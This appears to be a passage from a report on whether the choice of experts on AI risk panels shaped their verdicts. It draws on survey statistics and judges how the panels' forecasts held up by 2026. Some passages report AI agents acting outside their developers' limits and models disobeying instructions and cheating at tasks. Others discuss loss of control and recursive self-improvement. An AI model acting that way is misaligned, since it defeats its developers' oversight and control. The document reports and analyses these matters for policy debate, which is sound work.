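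The claim is that if a sponsor had chosen other qualified people and given them the same task at the same time, the group would have reached a different conclusion about catastrophic risk. Nobody can rerun a panel to check this, but if the claim is true, groups with different verdicts should have had different members, and anyone who served on two such groups should have disagreed with at least one of the verdicts. The members' views should also differ from those of the wider field by more than chance would produce.

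### How much did the groups overlap?

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names the 25 panelists of 2008–09. The table compares them with the people at the Future of Life Institute's first two conferences and the 17 authors AI100 lists for its 2016 report. "Risk organisations" here means the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

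| Group | People counted | AI researchers and computer scientists | Staff, associates and founders of risk organisations | Members of the 2009 panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | 25 | Nearly all | None | 25 |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | 77 | About 25 | About 20 | 5 |
| AI100 panel, 2016 | 17 | 13 | None | 5 |
| Asilomar, 2017 | 157 | About 65 | About 30 | 8 |

The counts by field are rough, and another reader of the biographies might classify a few people differently. Eric Horvitz isn't in the conference figures because he appears only as an organiser.

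The groups differ most in their share of people from risk organisations, who made up about a quarter of the Puerto Rico meeting, a fifth of the Asilomar meeting and none of either panel. The Puerto Rico organisers clearly didn't choose participants at random, and never claimed to. If one in a hundred of the people the institute might have invited had worked for a risk organisation, a random draw of 77 would have included about one of them.

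The panels differed less in where their participants worked. Google, including DeepMind, employed 11 of the 77 people in Puerto Rico (14%) and about 19 of the 157 at Asilomar (12%). The main newcomer at Asilomar in 2017 was OpenAI, with seven people. The AI100 panel was more academic, with 13 of its 17 members at universities.

Each sponsor also kept choosing people from the same circle. Of the 84 people whom the Future of Life Institute names in its biographies and group photograph from Puerto Rico, 48 were at Asilomar two years later. Five of AI100's 17 authors (Peter Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe) had sat on AAAI's 2009 panel. If the committee had instead drawn 17 names at random from a pool of 1,000 qualified people, it would on average have picked 0.4 members of that panel. Four more of the old panelists (Barbara Grosz, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom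 Mitchell) were on the Standing Committee that oversaw the study, so nine of the 24 people behind the 2016 report came from the 2009 panel.

This is good evidence that the organisers chose from a small circle of people, but only weak evidence of bias. Organisers in a hurry ask colleagues they can rely on to do the work, and the five returning members were a minority on the new panel.

Nine of the 25 AAAI panelists attended at least one of the institute's two conferences: Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Etzioni, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Parkes, Selman, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. Horvitz helped to organise both. The simplest version of the selection claim doesn't predict this much overlap between the reassuring panel and the worried conferences.

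### People who took part on both sides

MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, law professor Ryan Calo and Etzioni all co-wrote AI100's report, which came out in September 2016. Brynjolfsson was also on the organising committees for the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and the Asilomar conference in January 2017. Calo spoke at both conferences, and Etzioni was on the Asilomar panel about human-level AI.

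All three had therefore signed a report that found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and then took part in a conference that called for planning for existential risks. Nobody outside the organisers knows how they voted there, but they could have supported both texts without changing their minds. The AI100 sentence covers the period up to 2030, while the Asilomar principle has no date and calls only for effort in proportion to the expected impact. The two groups also had different charges and drafting rules, which could explain the difference in tone.

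AI100's remark that superhuman robots were probably not even possible is harder to reconcile with the Asilomar principle on capability. Anyone who accepted both within four months probably let one pass without objecting. That is easy to do in a report by 17 people, where each member cares about some chapters more than others.

Parkes sat on the 2009 panel, then spent a weekend at the Puerto Rico conference with Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky before joining the 2016 panel. In their report, he and the other 2016 panelists were no more worried than the 2009 panel had been. Perhaps those three did not persuade him, or perhaps he had little influence as one of 17 members of a panel asked to write about cities.

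Selman is the best documented case of a change over time. In 2015 he told the Puerto Rico meeting that many researchers had become more concerned because machine perception had started to work. Selman, Dietterich and Veloso all later held grants from the institute, but it announced them in July 2015, six months after his talk, so they can't explain what he said in January. In 2017, at the workshop before Asilomar, the three sat on a panel with the Swiss-based researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, according to Conn. The panel was called "Will we ever build human-level AI?", a question close to the old panel's.

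Ng fits the selection claim better. He was on the 2009 panel, and six years later he was still comparing the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His view stayed the same from one setting to the next, so a sponsor who invited him could have guessed what he would say.

### What do researchers think when nobody picks them for their views?

To tell whether a panel is unusual, you need to know what the field thinks, and the best evidence comes from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who have published AI papers. In its *FAQ*, Katja Grace writes that she has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey avoids some of the problems of a panel because AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading venues, whatever they think about risk. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions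 were identical to those in the two earlier surveys.

The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording on extinction, which came in three versions, with each participant seeing one:

- the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
- the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it
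- the probability that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

The median answer to the first version of the question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers.

Grace's team asked the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. Of these, 2,052 (10%) replied, and the team analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer on extinction or similar disempowerment had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

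The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it sounds. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents in a hundred answer differently. Only 51% gave 10% or more, so the median barely reached 10%.

Concern about a catastrophe was therefore common among these researchers well before the incidents of 2026. A group that treats the risk as worth planning for, like the one at Asilomar, is close to the middle of the field. A group that unanimously expected a catastrophe, or unanimously ruled one out, would be far from the middle.

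The low response rate weakens all this. About 760 respondents put the chance at 10% or more. They and any non-respondents who share that view could make up anywhere from about 4% of everyone invited, if no non-respondents share it, to about 96%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey can't rule out a sizeable skew. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about its future, or busy sceptics may be less willing.

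An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), offers some reassurance. The researchers contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018, and 20% responded. They compared respondents with non-respondents and found no worrying levels of bias. For example, 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men. But the researchers couldn't look up how worried non-respondents were about AI.

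The AI Impacts team also thinks its survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. Grace isn't a disinterested sponsor either. The Future of Life Institute's biographies for Asilomar describe her as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and she attended both conferences. She could influence the wording of the questions but couldn't choose who answered them.

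### What happens when people choose themselves?

A poll at Harvard shows how far a self-selected group's views can be from the field's. Before a public event on AI and existential risk, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. Some of the gap must have other causes, since the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and asked it more than two years later. But people who attend a talk on extinction are probably more worried about it than people who don't.

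Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research recorded 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it recruited through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. Nanda's 10% is also the median in the AI Impacts survey, so his estimate is less unusual among researchers than a listener might assume.

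In a small sample, the most pessimistic answers can all come from one workplace. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the three most pessimistic, who put the chance between 60% and 80%, were all mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number. Colleagues talk to each other, so an organiser who asks one worried professor for recommendations may end up with several worried participants.

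The question people are asked matters too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, only about twice the 12.5% expected if people had chosen at random. The centralisation of power came second with 23.5%. A panel choosing a short list of priorities could easily leave out a danger that many of its members take seriously, because each member ranks several others above it.

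### Does knowing the safety arguments make people worry?

If concern about AI depended mainly on how well people knew the arguments, sponsors could predict a panel's verdict from what its members had read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, concludes that many of them are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Expert estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe vary widely, from 99% for Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero for Yann LeCun, both of whom attended the Asilomar conference in 2017.

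This may explain the scepticism of the 2009 panel. Its members were experts in building AI, and few had reason to study writing on the intelligence explosion before Horvitz asked them to. But members did review that writing for the panel and still came away sceptical.

A link between knowledge and concern wouldn't show that the worried are right. Someone who already finds a danger plausible is more likely to read about it. Most people who know a lot about astrology believe in it, but not because studying it shows that it's true. To find out whether the arguments themselves persuade people, you would have to give them to people who hadn't chosen to read them and ask for their estimates before and after.

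### How often would chance produce a worried panel?

Suppose 30% of a field is worried about a catastrophe, and a sponsor randomly picks a panel of 17 people from that field, the same size as AI100's first panel. On average, about five of the panelists will be worried, but a majority would be nine.

The chance of getting exactly nine is 24,310 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7⁸, or 2.8%, where 24,310 is the number of ways to choose nine people out of 17. Adding the chances of ten through 17 brings the total to 4.0%. So if a panel like this had a worried majority, luck would be a poor explanation. Either the sponsor favoured worried people, or the worried members persuaded some of the others.

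A real poll comes close to the invented 30%. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Some 30.4% found this very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. The result of the calculation depends heavily on who counts as worried:

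| Who counts as worried | Share of researchers | Average number on a random panel of 17 | Chance of a worried majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puts extinction or similar at 25% or more (AI Impacts) | 26% | 4.4 | 1.6% |
| Finds a major risk within five years very plausible (Cybernews) | 30% | 5.2 | 4% |
| Puts extinction or similar at 10% or more (AI Impacts) | 51% | 8.7 | 53% |

If a 10% estimate counts as worried, a panel is slightly more likely than not to have a worried majority even without biased selection, so such a majority is not evidence of bias. Anyone who accuses a panel of bias therefore has to say first how worried its members were, and most panels have never published that.

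If 30% of the field is worried, a random panel of 17 has an unworried majority 96% of the time, so random selection could account for the reassuring reports of 2009 and 2016. A panel with no worried members would be suspicious, since the chance of drawing one at random is 0.7¹⁷, or about one in 430. But the field was probably less worried in 2016 than in 2026. If only 10% were worried then, a random panel of the same size would have had no worried members about 17% of the time.

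At least one member of the 2009 panel, David McAllester, took the intelligence explosion seriously, if Lance Fortnow's account of their chat is right. His view doesn't appear in the published text. Readers can't count a panel's worried members from its report, so this calculation is hard to use on any panel that doesn't poll its members.

It also assumes that members are recruited independently, and they usually aren't. Suppose the 17 people come as five groups of like-minded colleagues, three with three people and two with four, and each group has a 30% chance of being worried. The worried members are a majority whenever at least three groups are worried, which happens 16% of the time. In this example, recruiting through friends makes a worried majority four times as likely as independent recruitment would, even when nobody intends it.

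Persuasion could produce the same result as selection. With five worried members out of 17, four more would have to change their minds for a majority. Polls at the start and end would distinguish between the two explanations. The Harvard organisers took both. The Asilomar organisers also surveyed people before and after the discussions but never published the scores.

### Selection, charge, date or sponsor?

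Selection has three main rivals as an explanation. A panel's charge may have kept a danger out of the report, the evidence may have changed between two dates, and the sponsor may have influenced the result in some other way, for instance through money. Most comparisons between real groups change several of these at once:

| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI panels of 2009 and 2025 | Sponsor, seven members | Date, charge, the other members |
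| AI100 panels of 2016 and 2026 | Sponsor | Date, charge, members |
| AI100 in 2016 and Asilomar in 2017 | Date, three participants | Sponsor, charge, nearly everyone else |
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel, both 2026 | Date, chair | Sponsor, charge, most members |
| AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024 | Sponsor, questions, way of choosing people | Date, individual respondents |

The last comparison is the cleanest because no organiser had handpicked worried people. The researchers who answered in 2024 gave a higher median risk than those who answered in 2023, and the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. In 2016 that date had been 2061. Opinion in the field probably did change, as Selman had noticed among his colleagues, though with a 10% response rate it is possible that a different sort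 of person answered each time.

The surveys also show that wording affects answers. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. When the team asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and the team isn't sure why the answers are so far apart. If the wording of one question can change an answer this much, a charge that limits a panel to city life in 2030 can also change its verdict on extinction.

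Yoshua Bengio's two panels also bear on the charge that the choice of participants decided the verdict. He led both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, which came out five months apart. Only the first dealt with loss of control at length, and his opinion can't have caused that difference. The UN panel had a broader subject, less time, and a text that 40 members had to accept. But its members were also different people from the Safety Report's writers, so selection may have contributed.

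The best evidence that the choice of participants affected the verdict comes from the influence of individual members. In the European Commission's expert group, two of the 52 members got the section on long-term risks reduced to a footnote by threatening to leave. If the Commission had chosen two other ethicists, the section might well have stayed in the main text. It might never have existed if the Commission hadn't chosen Thomas Metzinger, who helped write it.

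The choice of participants clearly mattered in Puerto Rico as well, where most of the speakers on the intelligence explosion already took the danger seriously. But the participants only agreed to support more research, and many researchers with no ties to the institute later signed the letter. The selection probably had more effect on what the meeting discussed than on what the wider field was willing to sign.

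The sponsor's identity explains less of the verdict on its own. AAAI and Stanford both sponsored reassuring texts and later more worried ones, so their reputations or interests can't account for the change. The Future of Life Institute's texts also grew stronger, from a 2015 letter without the word "risk" to a 2025 call for a prohibition. A sponsor mostly influences the verdict by choosing the participants, writing the charge and deciding when to hold the meeting.

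The dates of the 2009 and 2016 panels, and the charges they were given, can explain most of their reassuring conclusions. The choice of members would be needed as a further explanation only if most of them held views that were unusual for their time. Selection is the obvious explanation for the agreement among participants in the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. Even if 51% of researchers agreed with the Beijing signatories about existential risk, the chance that 24 researchers drawn at random would all agree is about one in ten million.

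### Isn't a panel supposed to select experts?

Defenders of expert panels can answer that such panels are meant to select experts, just as a panel on heart surgery would consist of surgeons. Grosz and Stone wanted their report to be an assessment "by the people at the heart of technological developments in AI". They cite the philosopher James Moor, who observed that people in ethical arguments mostly agree about values and disagree about facts. If he is right, the people who know the facts should do most of the talking.

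The argument is strong on technical questions, such as whether engineers can verify a learning system. It is weaker on catastrophic risk because it isn't clear who the experts are. A surgeon has seen hundreds of operations succeed or fail, but no AI researcher has seen a superintelligence. Knowing how to train a model helps with part of the question, as does knowing about biological weapons or how organisations handle dangerous technology.

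Choosing safety researchers doesn't solve the problem, because many of them entered the field out of worry. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks. A panel of people like him would know the arguments very well, but very few members would have studied them and found them weak, since people who reach that conclusion tend to work on something else.

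A record of accurate forecasts would be a better qualification. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific, measurable predictions about AI and then checks how accurate they were, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. This works for questions that can be settled within a few years. Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, so a sponsor would have to assume that people who forecast AI's near future well are also better at judging its worst outcomes.

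An organiser who selects for expertise rather than for a conclusion would invite the same person even if they held the opposite opinion. The institute's invitations to Ng and LeCun in 2017 pass that test. AI100's panel had broad expertise but gave little weight to positions it considered excessively pessimistic, so it filtered opinions after its members had been chosen.

Employment is a further complication, because the people with the best knowledge of the most advanced systems work for the companies that sell them. Mary Phuong of DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

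## How have the panels' judgements held up?

The panels were most wrong about software. In 2016, AI100's first panel thought each new use of AI needed years of its own research, but companies now adapt a single language model to many jobs. The panels were roughly right or too optimistic about machines in the physical world. Their judgements about catastrophe are harder to check, because few of the people who feared one expected it by 2026.

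| Judgement | Verdict in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely (AAAI, 2009) | Not yet testable, but slow progress no longer supports it |
| A large-scale loss of control is unlikely (AAAI, 2009) | Not yet testable |
| Criminals may come to use AI, so work on defences should start early (AAAI, 2009) | Right |
| Each application needs years of specialised research (AI100, 2016) | Right in 2016, wrong now |
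| General-purpose AI is science fiction (two AI100 chairs, 2018) | Wrong for software |
| Self-driving vehicles will end traffic jams by 2030 (AI100, 2016) | Not yet testable, but very unlikely |
| Robots will be limited to narrow jobs (AI100, 2016) | Right so far |
| The value of people's work will shift gradually but markedly (AI100, 2016) | Too vague to test |
| Nobody should assume firm limits on what AI can do (Asilomar, 2017) | Right |
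| Developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (Asilomar, 2017) | Advice that companies have only partly followed |
| Self-improving systems need strict controls (Asilomar, 2017) | Advice that nobody has fully carried out |

### One model for many jobs

AI100's first panel accurately described the AI of 2016, when each application took years of its own research, but that description no longer fits most software. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that at Anthropic, lawyers have processed more contracts, accounts staff have processed more invoices and salespeople have closed more deals since they began using AI more. In 2016 each of those uses would have needed a separate research project. AI still takes years of work, but most of that work now goes into a model that many applications share. The 2016 description still fits self-driving cars,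 which engineers have spent well over a decade developing for a single task.

Opinion about human-level AI has changed as well. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that over the past decade the aim of building it has moved on from "far-fetched speculation". They work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build human-level AI, so they have a stake in this view. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* supports the idea that progress has been fast, since models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to be hard for years.

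This is also the best evidence for the Asilomar principle of Capability Caution, which warned against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Anyone who assumed a firm limit in 2017 would probably have been proved wrong by now. The principle doesn't support assuming that there are no limits, either.

### Forecasts for 2030

The 2016 panel wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" and expected that by 2030 "traffic jams and parking challenges become obsolete" in a typical North American city. In late 2026 people can hail a driverless taxi in some American cities, but humans still do most of the driving, and there are still traffic jams. Autonomous transport could still come close to being commonplace by 2030. The forecast about traffic jams and parking was doubtful from the start, because the panel also predicted that people would live further from work once cars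 drove themselves, which would put more traffic on the roads.

The panel was more careful about robots. It expected special-purpose machines to deliver packages and clean offices, but thought technical problems and the cost of reliable hardware would restrict them to narrow uses "for the foreseeable future". That judgement has held up. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive, but it means one failure in every 25 attempts at a single repetitive job. A home robot that dropped plates at that rate would break several a week, and it would also have to cope with stairs, pets and children.

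The panel thought that the value of people's contributions at work would shift "gradually, but markedly", which is loose enough to fit almost any outcome short of mass unemployment. The available detail comes from Anthropic, a very atypical employer. Business Today reports that junior technical hiring there fell from 27% to 9%, presumably as a share of all technical hires. In March 2026, AI agents worked more hours than Anthropic's staff for the first time. But the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or approve something, and the share of sessions spent setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% to 22%. Whether other employers will also hire fewer beginners and turn their staff into supervisors by 2030 is still open.

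### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

AAAI's panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion in 2009, when AI researchers called their own progress disappointing. Progress is no longer slow. In one test, AI systems have to rerun the work behind a published paper and check its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly fifteen months later.

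The AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does:

- Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Five months earlier the figure had been 1%. "Leads" means that Claude does the work and people supervise it only at a high level.
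- Anthropic also reported that AI writes most of its code. Journalists took different numbers from the same essay, as the titles of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* show.
- OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

These numbers measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the whole project moves, so they are weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than they sound. Suppose developing a model takes 100 days of work, and AI does 26 of them instantly. The other 74 days remain, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, no more than 10 of the 100 days could remain at human speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into it, because Claude writes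 code so quickly that the company now has to wait for people to review it.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has made the most direct outside measurement of the speed of AI progress. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and scores for unreleased models, and interview staff. On Anthropic's own index of tests, they estimated that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, since growth in computing power couldn't explain it.

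The best estimate is therefore close to a doubling, but METR hasn't shown a sustained one. Its estimate covers one company over about a year, and the low end of the range is far below two. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement. The period METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. The estimate could also prove too low if companies soon automate more of their research.

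Readers can't settle this themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

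METR's comparison also shows that staff impressions are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Some of them may be right about their own tasks, but by Amdahl's law the effect on the overall pace could still be small. McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the research but that it is hard to say by how much, and that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own.

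In an intelligence explosion, each round of improvement has to speed up the next, so a one-off doubling isn't enough. People still make the key decisions between rounds. The 2009 panelists could therefore still turn out to be right, although they gave no date by which anyone could check.

Their doubt about a large-scale loss of control is in a similar position. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that AI agents repeatedly acted outside their developers' limits during 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases, most of which aren't known to have caused real-world harm. This is a long way from AI that nobody can stop, but it is more than the 2009 panel prepared its readers for.

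The panel's warning about criminals has held up best, since AI has contributed to the recent rise in internet fraud. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI restricted the model to approved customers. A model that helps defenders repair a browser could also help criminals attack it.

### The paper of September 2026

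On 28 September 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a paper about the idea that the 2009 panel had doubted. Its 22 authors, all writing in a personal capacity, include Eric Horvitz, who commissioned and co-chaired that panel. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter are listed first, and the others include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek.

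GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, describes an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only a few thousand people now do the most advanced AI research. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow, so once AI reaches expert level, one developer could have the equivalent of millions of researchers. They could build a better model, which would make the workforce more capable again.

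Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese account of the paper, explains that the loop accelerates if r is above 1. r is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, who finish the next doubling of effort sooner. If r is 0.8, the chips can run only 1.7 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes longer.

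The authors cite estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, from the history of three areas of AI research. In the simple model above, each doubling would take 13% less time than the previous one at the low end and 46% less at the high end. The authors calculate that if AI research became fully automatic and returns stayed in this range, progress could reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

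They list several things that could prevent this. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), today's models still disobey instructions and cheat at tasks, and training a large one takes three months or more, no matter how many AI researchers are waiting. High-quality data from the internet may run short after 2028, and the easiest improvements may already have been made.

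The authors think no explosion has begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. They call their evidence preliminary, mixed and in places indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere*.

| | AAAI panel, 2009 | The 22 authors, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion | Overall scepticism | Far from certain, but possible within years |
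| Loss of control | Overall scepticism about a large-scale one | Could, in the extreme case, lead to extinction |
| Evidence | Professional judgement and a review of earlier writing | Company data, trends in tests, estimates of r |
| Advice | Tell the public that radical outcomes are unlikely, and turn to nearer problems | Heads of government should prepare urgently |

The two texts don't quite contradict each other. Someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10% could call it unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it. But the advice has almost reversed. Horvitz's name is on both texts, which suggests the evidence changed his emphasis, though he may also have been less sceptical in 2009 than the panel he was summarising. Hinton wrote in October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but many leading researchers have only recently come to believe one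 could happen soon.

The 2009 panel had also asked researchers to define the intelligence explosion better and distinguish its kinds, which they have now done. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates one in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip designs, and one in which it also adds chip factories. The 22 authors concentrate on software, because a company can improve it without waiting for new factories.

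Like the sign-on statements, the paper doesn't measure expert opinion, but it gives reasons that readers can check, including reasons why its conclusions might be wrong.

### Racing and self-improvement

Developers have only partly followed Race Avoidance, the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety. They have cooperated to some extent. Anthropic let METR inspect its data, and people from rival companies wrote the September paper together.

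The race has continued all the same. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, while METR was finding that his own company, Anthropic, had sped up. In November a new Anthropic model replaced a Google model at the top of a widely used ranking. Governments are racing too. Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca* reports that Donald Trump has said whoever wins superintelligence wins.

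Racing alone doesn't break the principle if everyone stays careful. But the 2026 Singapore agenda found that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, which can fairly be called cutting corners.

The principle on recursive self-improvement calls for "strict safety and control measures". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists a White House memorandum and the EU's AI Act among the texts that treat recursive self-improvement as a key concern. But the 22 authors found that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what to report. Without that information, governments can't enforce strict controls. The authors suggest placing independent auditors inside the companies, as the United States does with nuclear inspectors.

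Companies could also avoid the 2017 principle because it covers only systems *designed* to improve themselves. Claude's developers, for example, could say that the principle doesn't apply to Claude, a general-purpose product that happens to be good at AI research.

### Why nobody can claim victory on catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, but this is very weak evidence for the optimists. Suppose that in 2009 an optimist put the chance of one by 2026 at zero, and a pessimist put it at 1% because she expected the danger to come after 2040. An observer who found them equally credible should now give the optimist's view a weight of 50.25%, up from 50%. If the pessimist had put the chance at 50%, the observer should now give the pessimist's view a weight of only a third.

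If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record that the pessimists were right. A smaller disaster would be a better test of their forecasts. Hinton told Channel 4 News that an AI "Chernobyl" is coming (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Other people could check that forecast if it had a date and a definition of what would count as such a disaster.

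This year's incidents don't prove the pessimists right either. Pessimists expected AI systems to pursue tasks in ways their developers had forbidden, and this has happened. But optimists expected people to notice such behaviour and correct it before it did great damage, and so far that has mostly happened too.

A panel can also be wrong about what AI will be able to do and still be right about the risk. The risk of catastrophe from loss of control is roughly the chance that companies build capable enough systems, multiplied by the chance that people then lose control with disastrous results. Suppose the members of the 2009 panel privately thought these chances were 10% and 2% by 2040, which gives an overall risk of 0.2%. If the first number should have been 80%, the risk is 1.6%, which is eight times as high but which plenty of people would still call low. Someone who accepts the same 80%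 but puts the second number at 50% gets a risk of 40%.

Progress since 2009 has mostly changed the first number. The second depends on whether safety research works and whether companies use it, and there is much less evidence about that. Similarly, the first AI100 panel's reason for seeing no imminent threat now looks poor, but its conclusion may well hold until its 2030 deadline.

### What today's sceptics get right

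The most serious sceptics attack the assumptions about growth. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the idea that machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people haven't adequately supported the growth assumptions it rests on. He was responding to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, before the September paper came out. The estimates of r are an attempt to supply the missing support.

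The same objection applies to those estimates, which come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power. If some of the improvement came from the extra experiments this allowed, r for researchers alone would be lower. A small reduction from 1.2, the bottom of the range, would put r below 1, and the explosion would then fade out.

*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's past predictions. It also reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. A poor forecasting record is a fair reason to trust someone's next forecast less, but the same rule should apply to the sceptics of 2009 and 2016. Huang, whose company sells the chips, also said that nobody is building more computing capacity than the people who ask to be slowed down.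 He has a point about the companies' sincerity, but the danger could be real even if everyone warning of it is insincere.

Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that growth often levels off. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, because its curves show no flattening so far. But growth can look exponential for years before it levels off. A plot of passenger aircraft speeds made in the 1950s would have shown no flattening, though speeds levelled off later.
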